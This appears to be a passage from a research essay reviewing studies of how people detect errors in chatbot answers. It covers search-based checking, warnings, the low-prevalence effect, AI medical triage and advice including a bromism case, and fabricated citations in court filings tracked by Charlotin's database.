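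People's general opinions of AI seem to offer little protection. Participants in a study by Anderl and colleagues said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots and voice assistants, but they had rated specific pieces of information as more credible when the information came from chatbots and voice assistants.

### Whether checking repairs the problem

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested how much web search results help people judge an answer. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write a true, a slightly false and a badly false answer to each of 54 questions on subjects such as health and law. Each of 560 American participants rated nine answers, three of each kind, for accuracy on a five-point scale. One group saw only the answers. Another saw the top three Google results beside each answer, and a third searched Google themselves, using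 a supplied query that they could change.

Without search results, participants rated true answers 3.98 on average and slightly false ones 3.66, a difference of 0.32 points. The difference grew to 0.62 when they saw Google results and to 0.74 when they searched for themselves. For badly false answers, it grew from 0.97 to 1.34 and 1.53. Search results therefore helped people tell true answers from false ones and didn't just make them more sceptical. People who searched for themselves also believed the true answers more than the other groups did, while seeing results without searching didn't increase belief in true answers. The search results were equally good in both cases, so the researchers suggest that people are wary of evidence that an AI system supplies for its own answers.

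Even after the improvement, participants rated slightly false answers at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, although about nine in ten search results contained a correct answer. People who enjoy analytical thinking rated badly false answers lower than others did, but not slightly false ones. They were still more confident in their ratings.

Searching can also make people less accurate. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which this happened when searches turned up misinformation. Similarly, the accountant lost her doubts when she found a second website recommending a low-fat diet. The search results in this experiment were unusually reliable, and everyone in the third group had to search, whereas most people don't check when they have the choice.

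Kim and colleagues recorded who opened Theta's links, and 189 of their 308 participants never opened one. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but when Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link still gave the correct answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Part of that difference may be due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't.

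In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but many still relied on the chatbot too much. Some who trusted the chatbot highly asked it to check its own answer. Others consulted outside sources but used them to confirm what the chatbot had already told them. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

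In Kim and colleagues' small first study, participants returned to questions they had already answered and tried follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and one reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated itself. In Goldman's terms, a model that repeats its own mistake is a non-discriminating reflector of itself, so the repetition is not further evidence that the answer is right. Checking sources worked better than asking again. One participant accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

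People may also feel doubt and do nothing about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a language model's answers and logged how 77 people used the model for quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task. Some hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway.

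### Warnings and constant hedging

Chatbot companies commonly display a notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is the same beside every answer, so readers can't use it to decide which answer to doubt, but it might still help by making them read more carefully. Nahar and colleagues report that warnings in their earlier experiment helped people tell invented content from genuine content.

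Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested a warning with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a Tokyo school. The pupils practised systems of linear equations in a tutoring system in which a fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. Some read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw only a notice to read its messages carefully. Pupils who read the warning asked for more hints, an average of 1.09 per step against 0.75, but made about as many errors and spent about as long on each step.

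Maddox followed fixed rules rather than using a language model, and it never made a mistake, so the pupils had no wrong hints to catch and rejecting any hint would have been a false alarm. The experiment therefore can't show whether the warning helped pupils tell right hints from wrong ones. Oddly, pupils who had just been warned that Maddox could be wrong asked it for more help. The researchers suggest that they may have doubted its first hint and wanted another to clarify it, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the researchers don't report whether the warning affected learning.

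A chatbot can also put the warning into its answers. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most learners struggled to spot a chatbot's factual errors even with internet access. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) then tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty with people learning science and technology. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. A constant hedge probably leads people to use the chatbot less, which protects them from its errors but also deprives them of its correct explanations. The researchers concluded that the signal of uncertainty has to be more credible. One way to achieve this is Steyvers and colleagues' matched wording, which hedges mainly where the model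 is likely to be wrong.

The same team also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting errors involving logical fallacies, but they didn't consult other resources more often. A short answer has less text in which a fallacy could go unnoticed, but a reader would still have to look up a plausible false fact to detect the error.

### When errors are rare

People in these experiments saw wrong answers constantly. Errors may be much rarer in everyday use, and psychologists have found that people searching images for a target miss it more often when few of the images contain one. They call this the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

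The low-prevalence effect matters outside the laboratory because many important targets are rare. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff, and others in which drivers noticed road hazards less often when hazards were rare.

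The bell-curve model behind d' predicts some of this. Suppose that a share p of answers is wrong, and that a reader considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad. The reader makes the fewest mistakes overall by setting the threshold for flagging at

k = d'/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

With a d' of 2 and half the answers wrong, the best threshold is 1 and the reader catches 84% of the errors. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, the best threshold is about 3.3 and the same reader catches about 10%. The reader is just as able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but when errors are rare, it takes stronger evidence to make an error likely. Setting the threshold this way stops making sense when a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary check, as with a drug dose.

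Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A higher threshold and wandering attention could both contribute to misses, and they require different remedies.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of trials where targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also raised the number of false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

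Reading an AI answer differs from visual search in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. A radiologist knows what a tumour looks like and is looking for one, while a chatbot user usually wants the answer and isn't looking for errors. The experiments on AI answers described above don't settle this, because none of them varied how often the answers were wrong. Theta was wrong half the time, two thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were false, and the models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments got between 37% and 50% of the questions wrong. Participants who saw so many errors may have been more alert than people who use a model that is nearly always right.

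If the effect did carry over at the size Wolfe and colleagues measured, more reliable models would still leave users with fewer undetected errors. Out of 1,000 answers, a user would miss 35 of the 500 errors if half the answers were wrong, and three of the 10 errors if 1% were wrong. But the user would be about four times as likely to miss each remaining error.

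## Medical advice

Most participants in those experiments judged trivia, exam questions or short factual texts. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the telemedicine site HealthTap. One came from an American football player asking how to tape his fingers, another from the parent of a coughing baby. The researchers kept the doctors' replies and had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answer the same questions.

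Four physicians then judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody chose no and at most two chose maybe. 56% of the answers met this standard, and the other 44% counted as low accuracy. The researchers picked 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy answers, added 30 of the doctors' answers and ran three experiments with 100 people each, nearly all of whom passed the screening. Each person rated ten answers.

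### Good answers, bad answers and doctors' answers

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, and they were roughly as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In the second, they rated the answers without being told the source:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
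|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would then seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The low-accuracy answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers. This does not quite mean that people trusted bad advice as much as good advice, because the researchers did not sort the doctors' answers by accuracy before showing them to participants. Some of the doctors' answers were also badly written (one began "2 difficulties with: this question"). Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than GPT-3's, and may have rated them lower for that reason.

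Participants called 13% of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers invalid, compared with 5% of its high-accuracy ones. If those figures are the hit rate and the false alarm rate, d' is about 0.5, so participants could tell the two apart a little, but they still accepted most of the low-accuracy answers. They were also almost as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the high-accuracy ones.

Non-experts can miss an error in medical advice because the answer sounds sensibly cautious. In one exchange, somebody asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a chest drain. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed", which sounds reasonable to a reader who doesn't know where the air comes from.

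The physicians' own judgements depended on whether they knew the source. The four who sorted GPT-3's answers knew that an AI system had written them. Three of the four also rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and gave the AI answers lower scores for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers with the source hidden and found no significant difference on any of the three.

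Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been acceptable, because an answer with three maybes and one yes went into the low group even though no physician had called it wrong. However, a general prejudice against AI can't explain why some of GPT-3's answers did better than others, since it would have lowered the marks of all of them. The low group was probably worse than the high group, but participants may have missed fewer real errors than the 87% suggests.

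In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of who had written them. The labels had little effect overall. Crediting a doctor raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones. Labelling an answer as AI-written would therefore probably do little to help people spot a bad one.

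Shekar and colleagues also warn in their abstract that low-accuracy answers led people to seek unnecessary medical attention. The ratings offer little support for this, since they did not differ significantly among the three kinds of answer. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, and real patients might be more careful or more desperate.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

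Shekar's participants read finished answers to other people's questions. A patient using a chatbot must also decide what to tell it and choose among its suggestions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested that whole process with 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain bleed, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each. Participants played the patient with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind.

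When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

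It would be a mistake to conclude that people overlooked the chatbots' errors two times out of three. The right diagnosis disappeared in stages, and only some of the loss has to do with detecting errors:

| Where the researchers looked | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The conversation between model and participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
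| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Much of the first drop occurred because participants left out facts. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Even a doctor who read only that conversation might have found nothing wrong with the chatbot's reply.

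The second drop is larger. In about half of the conversations where the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Bean and colleagues write that chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations, "which people struggled with".

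In roughly three in ten conversations, the chatbot mentioned no relevant condition, so participants had no correct suggestion to choose. They could only have become suspicious and looked elsewhere, and the study did not measure how often they did.

Excessive trust doesn't explain these results well either, because a participant who had pasted the whole scenario into the chat and copied out the diagnosis would probably have beaten nearly everyone else. Some participants did rely on a poor clue, though. When asked to justify a choice, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

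Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, which is ordinary advice for a migraine, so it would hardly have seemed odd to someone who didn't know that suddenness matters. A doctor would have asked how quickly the headache came on, and would probably have worried about the stiff neck anyway, so the participant's omission and the model's error both contributed to the bad advice.

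### What newer models change

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, but the paper appeared in February 2026, when all three models were old. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a clinician, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

Newer models do well on written cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six frontier models recommended an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time on 60 cases, and 78.7% when the researchers rewrote the cases as free text. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found few missed emergencies. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, recognised 27 of 28 emergencies, but chose the right level of urgency in only 59.8% of all cases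 and tended to recommend more urgent care than necessary.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models with questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three still sometimes made dangerous mistakes by recommending too little urgency or leaving out warning signs.

None of these tests had lay users describe symptoms in their own words and then decide what to do, so they can't show whether the losses in Bean's table have shrunk. AI systems are a poor substitute for such users. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and its results in a given scenario did not predict how often people named the right condition there.

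Better models could still reduce both losses. OpenAI is working with more than 250 physicians, partly to make its models ask follow-up questions more often, according to Cha in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*. Those questions would help patients who don't know which facts matter. A model that suggested fewer wrong conditions would also leave patients with less sorting to do.

### What the errors look like

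Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute led an audit of health answers from Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. His team asked each chatbot 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead lay users to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance. Half of the answers were problematic and a fifth were highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

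One question was which alternative therapies work better than chemotherapy. The chatbots usually warned first that alternatives can be harmful and may lack scientific support, but then listed some anyway, including acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets", Health Tech World reports. Some chatbots also named clinics that oppose chemotherapy. The warning is correct, and a patient who recognises this may trust the rest of the answer more.

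Other questions contained a false assumption, such as one that asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. Someone who asks that already believes in the benefits, so an answer that recommends an amount will look right to them. Kim and colleagues' participants likewise doubted Theta mostly when it contradicted their beliefs.

The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and declined only two of the 250 questions. Their answers usually required a university education to understand. A careful reader would have found better reason for doubt in the references, since no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

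Tiller's team chose subjects full of misinformation and wrote questions meant to push the chatbots towards it, so the 50% figure is not an error rate for everyday use. They acknowledge that this approach may have inflated the result. In HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice*, Tiller defends the wording by saying that "a lot of people are asking exactly those questions". He may well be right about raw milk, but most health questions don't contain a false assumption. Draelos and colleagues used queries from patients seeking medical advice and found 21.6% to 43.2% of answers problematic, depending on the model, and 5% to 13% unsafe, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*.

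Later models seem to make fewer blatant mistakes, at least on some subjects. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* tested models including GPT-5.5 and found that none of the 100 answers gave harmful advice or contradicted the guidelines, but that answers from Kimi and Gemini more often left out key information. Patients would find such omissions harder to notice than a blatant mistake such as a recommendation to drink raw milk.

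Chatbots also still give bad references. In the rosacea study, between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated. A patient can look up a reference to see whether it exists, but a misstated source is harder to catch. *Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese* examined answers to questions about Ménière's disease, an inner ear disorder, and found only one that disagreed with the medical guideline. That answer was detailed and cited several references, but it wrongly said that the guideline recommends a particular treatment.

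### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him for psychiatric treatment. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. For three months he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide he bought online.

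A man had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, was bad for him, and was surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They suspect the answer the man received referred to some other use, such as cleaning. If so, what he read may have been true, and the error was the missing warning.

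A chemist would have seen why replacing chloride with bromide sounded reasonable and why it was dangerous. The two belong to the same chemical family and behave alike in many reactions, so bromide can also take the place of chloride in body fluids and then harm the nervous system, as *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke’s encephalopathy* explains. A chemist who didn't know this would at least have wanted to find out what bromide does in the body before eating it for months.

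Doctors once knew this well. Bromide was a common ingredient of remedies for insomnia and anxiety in the early 20th century, and bromide poisoning may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. Doctors also used bromide to treat epilepsy, and *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) records that they cut their patients' table salt so they could halve the dose. The man had unknowingly put himself on a similar regimen. His bromide level was more than four times the highest among volunteers who took measured daily doses for 12 weeks in an experiment cited in *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*.

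Suspicion was the first of the four abilities to fail. He could easily have verified the answer, since a search for sodium bromide and poisoning would have turned up the danger, and he was clearly willing to read about salt. He knew enough about nutrition to think of the experiment but not enough to doubt it. Under OpenAI's terms, users should not rely on its output as a sole source, as a spokesperson pointed out to Live Science (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). But a general warning like this gave him no particular reason to doubt this answer.

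The hospital's laboratory test also failed to distinguish bromide from chloride, so it showed a high chloride level in a man who had been avoiding chloride. The doctors realised that the reading was probably false because it didn't fit with his normal sodium level, and poisoning specialists helped them trace it to bromide. A lay user would not have known how to compare the two levels.

### Why experience teaches patients so little

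Over three months, the man noticed acne, fatigue, poor sleep and unusual thirst, but he misinterpreted these symptoms, each of which could have had many causes. By the time he went to hospital he was paranoid, and he blamed his neighbour. He told the doctors about the bromide only after treatment.

Delayed harm is easy to blame on something else, and most bad medical advice does no visible harm because most complaints clear up without treatment. Suppose one headache in 100 is a sign of something dangerous, and a chatbot tells everyone with a headache to rest. It misses every dangerous case, yet 99% of its users get better. Someone who consults it about ten headaches over the years has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never having a dangerous one. That person will remember ten pieces of good advice, just as they would if the chatbot could recognise every emergency.

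Medical advice is a credence good because a patient cannot learn from the result without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The participant whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room never saw the message telling someone else to go to hospital. Bean and colleagues could compare the two messages only because they had both transcripts.

Cha reports that in a survey by West Health and Gallup, 14% of the people who use AI for health information, or about 14 million Americans, said they had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of the AI's answers. Most of them presumably recovered and concluded that they had been right to stay at home. Those who did not recover can rarely know whether a doctor would have helped.

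Experience is more useful when the result is quick and has an obvious cause. The football player who asked about taping his fingers would soon notice if the tape was too tight, but he would find it harder to tell whether the tape prevented injuries, because he can't know how many he would have had without it.

### What patients can catch

Patients are the best judges of whether an answer gets their allergies, medical history and current medicines right. One HealthTap user asked whether cannabis would interfere with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker. That person would notice if the answer discussed the wrong drug or assumed there was no pacemaker, but would have to trust its claims about interactions.

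Someone who is allergic to penicillin will reject advice to take penicillin but may accept amoxicillin because they don't know it is a type of penicillin. Telling the chatbot about the allergy at the start is safer than checking the answer for conflicts afterwards.

In a study by Bean and colleagues, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted a scenario about kidney stone pain, but the participant directed it back to the symptoms and reached the right conclusion. Errors about a patient's circumstances can also be obvious. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number to a participant in the UK.

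Patients can also see when a chatbot has focused on one detail, as one did with the words "Saudi Arabia" in a participant's message. They have a harder time judging whether that detail is important. The trip was not central to that scenario, but recent travel could be the most important fact in another illness.

One participant seems to have deliberately withheld information, then used it to test whether the conditions the chatbot suggested were correct. This check needs little medical training, since the patient only has to ask whether the suggested illness would also explain the symptom they withheld. Withholding a symptom is risky if the chatbot can't recognise an emergency without it, so the patient should mention it before acting on the advice.

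## Legal advice and court filings

When someone takes an AI-written argument to court, their opponent gains from finding its mistakes, whereas a patient who follows bad advice at home usually has nobody looking for them. Judges also record some of the mistakes that opponents find. But most legal advice never reaches court. A tenant who wrongly believes that her landlord can evict her may just move out without anyone noticing the mistake.

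### Advice from lawyers and from a model

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK on how lay users respond to legal advice. It cites an earlier survey in which 45% of participants said they would be likely to ask a language model for legal advice in future.

The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from a Reddit forum. GPT-4o answered each question in one paragraph. Three lawyers did the same for the questions in their own specialties. In the first two experiments, each participant read one answer to every question, nine from the model and nine from the lawyers. For each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

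| | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were slightly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', and this held with new participants in the second experiment. People who knew the source showed no significant preference. Schneiders and colleagues suspect that some of them felt they ought to trust a lawyer and so rated the lawyers higher. But the statistical evidence that knowing the source changed people's preference was weak.

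The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and the model's 124, so length can't explain the preference. The model's answers scored as harder to read on an index based on sentence length and long words, so participants may have mistaken difficult language for good advice. Some participants in the first two experiments may also have thought they were reading a lawyer's advice, because three of the model's answers opened with words such as "As a lawyer". The researchers removed these words only for the third experiment.

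In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or a model had written each answer. Their AUC was 0.59 (a d' of about 0.32), so they could recognise the source a little better than chance. This does not show that they could tell whether the advice was sound, because some of the model's answers used American spellings such as "offense", which would help a British reader guess who wrote them.

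Nobody planted errors in the answers or assessed their accuracy, so the study can't show how often participants detected errors. Preferring the model's advice would be harmless if that advice was better. The published examples do show how two answers can differ in ways that someone who reads only one can't see.

One question came from a tenant whose landlord had agreed to a dog but was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. GPT-4o replied that the spoken permission could count as a change to the contract if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer thought this would be hard to argue, and said that a clause allowing changes only in writing would be binding. A tenant with only the model's answer would look for evidence of the conversation and might never check the lease for such a clause.

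In another example, a council had refused permission for a metal fence, and the model advised the owner to comply. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The owner assumed the council had the power to refuse, and the model accepted this. If the lawyer was right, the owner might have given up the fence unnecessarily, and the mistake would never have reached a court.

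### What a record of court decisions can show

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, realised there was little data on how often court filings contain material invented by AI, so he began a database of decisions about such filings. He had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, as Hicks reports. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

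Charlotin's database generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Often nobody has confirmed that the party used AI, or which tool. In spring 2026, the database held 1,522 cases and marked AI use as only "implied" in 38 of the latest 50. A few of these could be ordinary human errors, which judges saw in briefs long before AI.

The same 50 decisions, all from nine days in March and April 2026, show how the errors that courts catch tend to occur together:

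| What the database recorded | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Only cases, laws or documents that do not exist | 16 | 4 |
| Non-existent sources together with false quotations, misstated sources or outdated law | 13 | 9 |
| Only false quotations, misstated sources or outdated law | 5 | 2 |
| No specific error | 1 | 0 |

In 42 of the 50 decisions, at least one source did not exist. The subtler errors appeared in 29, but in 22 of those the party had also cited something non-existent. One likely reason is that a fake case makes the judge or the opponent read the other citations closely. Another may be that careless filers make both kinds of mistake. If the first explanation is right, a brief that misstates real cases but invents none is much more likely to go unnoticed.

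Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides citation errors into five kinds. A database lookup can find citations that do not exist and case names that do not match their citations. A person or program must read the court's opinion to find the other three kinds.

Courts may not have time to do the reading needed to catch AI errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo of Texas, who wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding erroneous AI citations. She had just sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which opposing counsel had supplied.

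A fake case enters the database only if the judge or the opponent notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. If each of these happened half the time, the database would contain one in eight of the fake cases filed. Nobody knows the true proportions. Charlotin says his coverage is particularly strong for the United States, where court information is easier to get, so the number of entries from a country is a poor guide to how often its litigants file fake cases.

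Several Canadian courts require people to disclose their use of AI, but according to Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025), there is no reliable way to identify undisclosed use unless something goes wrong. Invented material in filings is probably far more common than reported, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025), since nearly 70% of the lawyers Bloomberg Law surveyed used AI for legal research.

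Every entry in the database is an error that the filer missed and somebody else caught. The database leaves out the fakes that litigants removed before filing and those that nobody caught, so it cannot show what share of errors users miss.

The count of 800 lawyers also doesn't show whether lawyers are better or worse than self-represented litigants at detecting AI errors, since that would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each group made.

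### Why people file cases that do not exist

Anyone with a citation can look it up for free in a minute or two. The lawyers in the database also had legal training, and usually colleagues they could ask. Their filings show that people can miss an error they are able to catch if they don't suspect it or don't act on their suspicion. Nine of the ten scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study did the same when they overlooked false citation details.

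A fake case also tends to support what the litigant already believes, which gives them little reason to doubt it. Searching for precedents by hand mostly turns up cases that fit only partly, while an invented case can fit the argument exactly. A lawyer might find such a perfect match suspicious, but a self-represented litigant, who may never have read a judgment, has less idea of how rare perfect precedents are.

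Lawyers still need to check the output of professional tools. Two of the 15 lawyers in the spring sample had used CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the legal research service Westlaw, and both had cited sources that do not exist. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who used Charlotin's database to study which lawyers file such briefs, notes that AI legal research tools have proved more fallible than claimed. A lawyer who trusts such a tool because it comes from a legal publisher is relying on credentials, the third of Goldman's sources of evidence.

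Some people keep citing fake cases even after being caught. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in a mortgage foreclosure in which the defendant's lawyer cited six cases that do not exist. After opposing counsel discovered this, the defence called the fakes citation or formatting errors and cited more. In its reply brief, the defence acknowledged "a serious error" but included still more, bringing the total in the appeal to 23 fake citations. By then the lawyer had good reason to be suspicious and knew what to check.

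Others respond to the doubt by asking the same AI about it. The Law Gazette reports that a judge in London queried a citation from the law firm Pinsent Masons, which was piloting an AI tool. The junior associate who had submitted it replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. Similarly, participants in Kim and colleagues' first study asked ChatGPT why it might be wrong.

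Courts give feedback that medicine rarely offers. A litigant who cites a fake case learns that the AI's answer was wrong if the fake is discovered, and is often penalized. An Oregon court dismissed a self-represented litigant's petition because of her fabricated citations, and a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer who had used ChatGPT and ordered costs of $35,603. Other people presumably learn from these cases to look up their citations, but they learn much less about needless concessions because nobody is punished for making them.

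### Fewer fake cases in 2026

The number of cases in Charlotin's database rose steeply at first, and Social Science Space describes the growth during 2025 as an explosion. In 2026, the quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, Charlotin had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, a daily rate about half that of the third.

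Robert reports that Charlotin, who calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue", attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. This is plausible, because a model that searches a database of real cases is less likely to invent one. Users may also have become more careful, since three years of publicity about fake cases must have reached many lawyers and some litigants. The counts can't separate these explanations, because a court sees only the finished brief.

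Part of the 19% decline over three quarters may not be real. Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them, often through referrals, so the latest quarter is always incomplete. Judges may also have become less inclined to discuss a fake case at length now that they have seen so many. But these effects would have to be large to account for the whole decline.

The counts may also understate the improvement. In Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, several Canadian courts said that more self-represented litigants seem to be using AI for their submissions and that litigants are filing more material. If AI use also grew elsewhere in 2026, the share of AI-assisted filings with a fake case fell by more than 19%.

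Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Courts hear millions of cases a year, so even several times the number in his database would be a small fraction. But *Legal Hallucination*, which found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, calls the problem systemic and notes that judges repeatedly complain about the time it wastes. Both views could be right, since a single fake case can take up hours of a judge's time. Both mainly concern errors that courts can identify, and Charlotin's reassurance doesn't extend to errors that courts can't detect.

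### Whether subtler errors have increased

In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If fake cases are becoming rarer, subtler errors could be increasing in number, or they could only be making up a larger share of the errors that remain.

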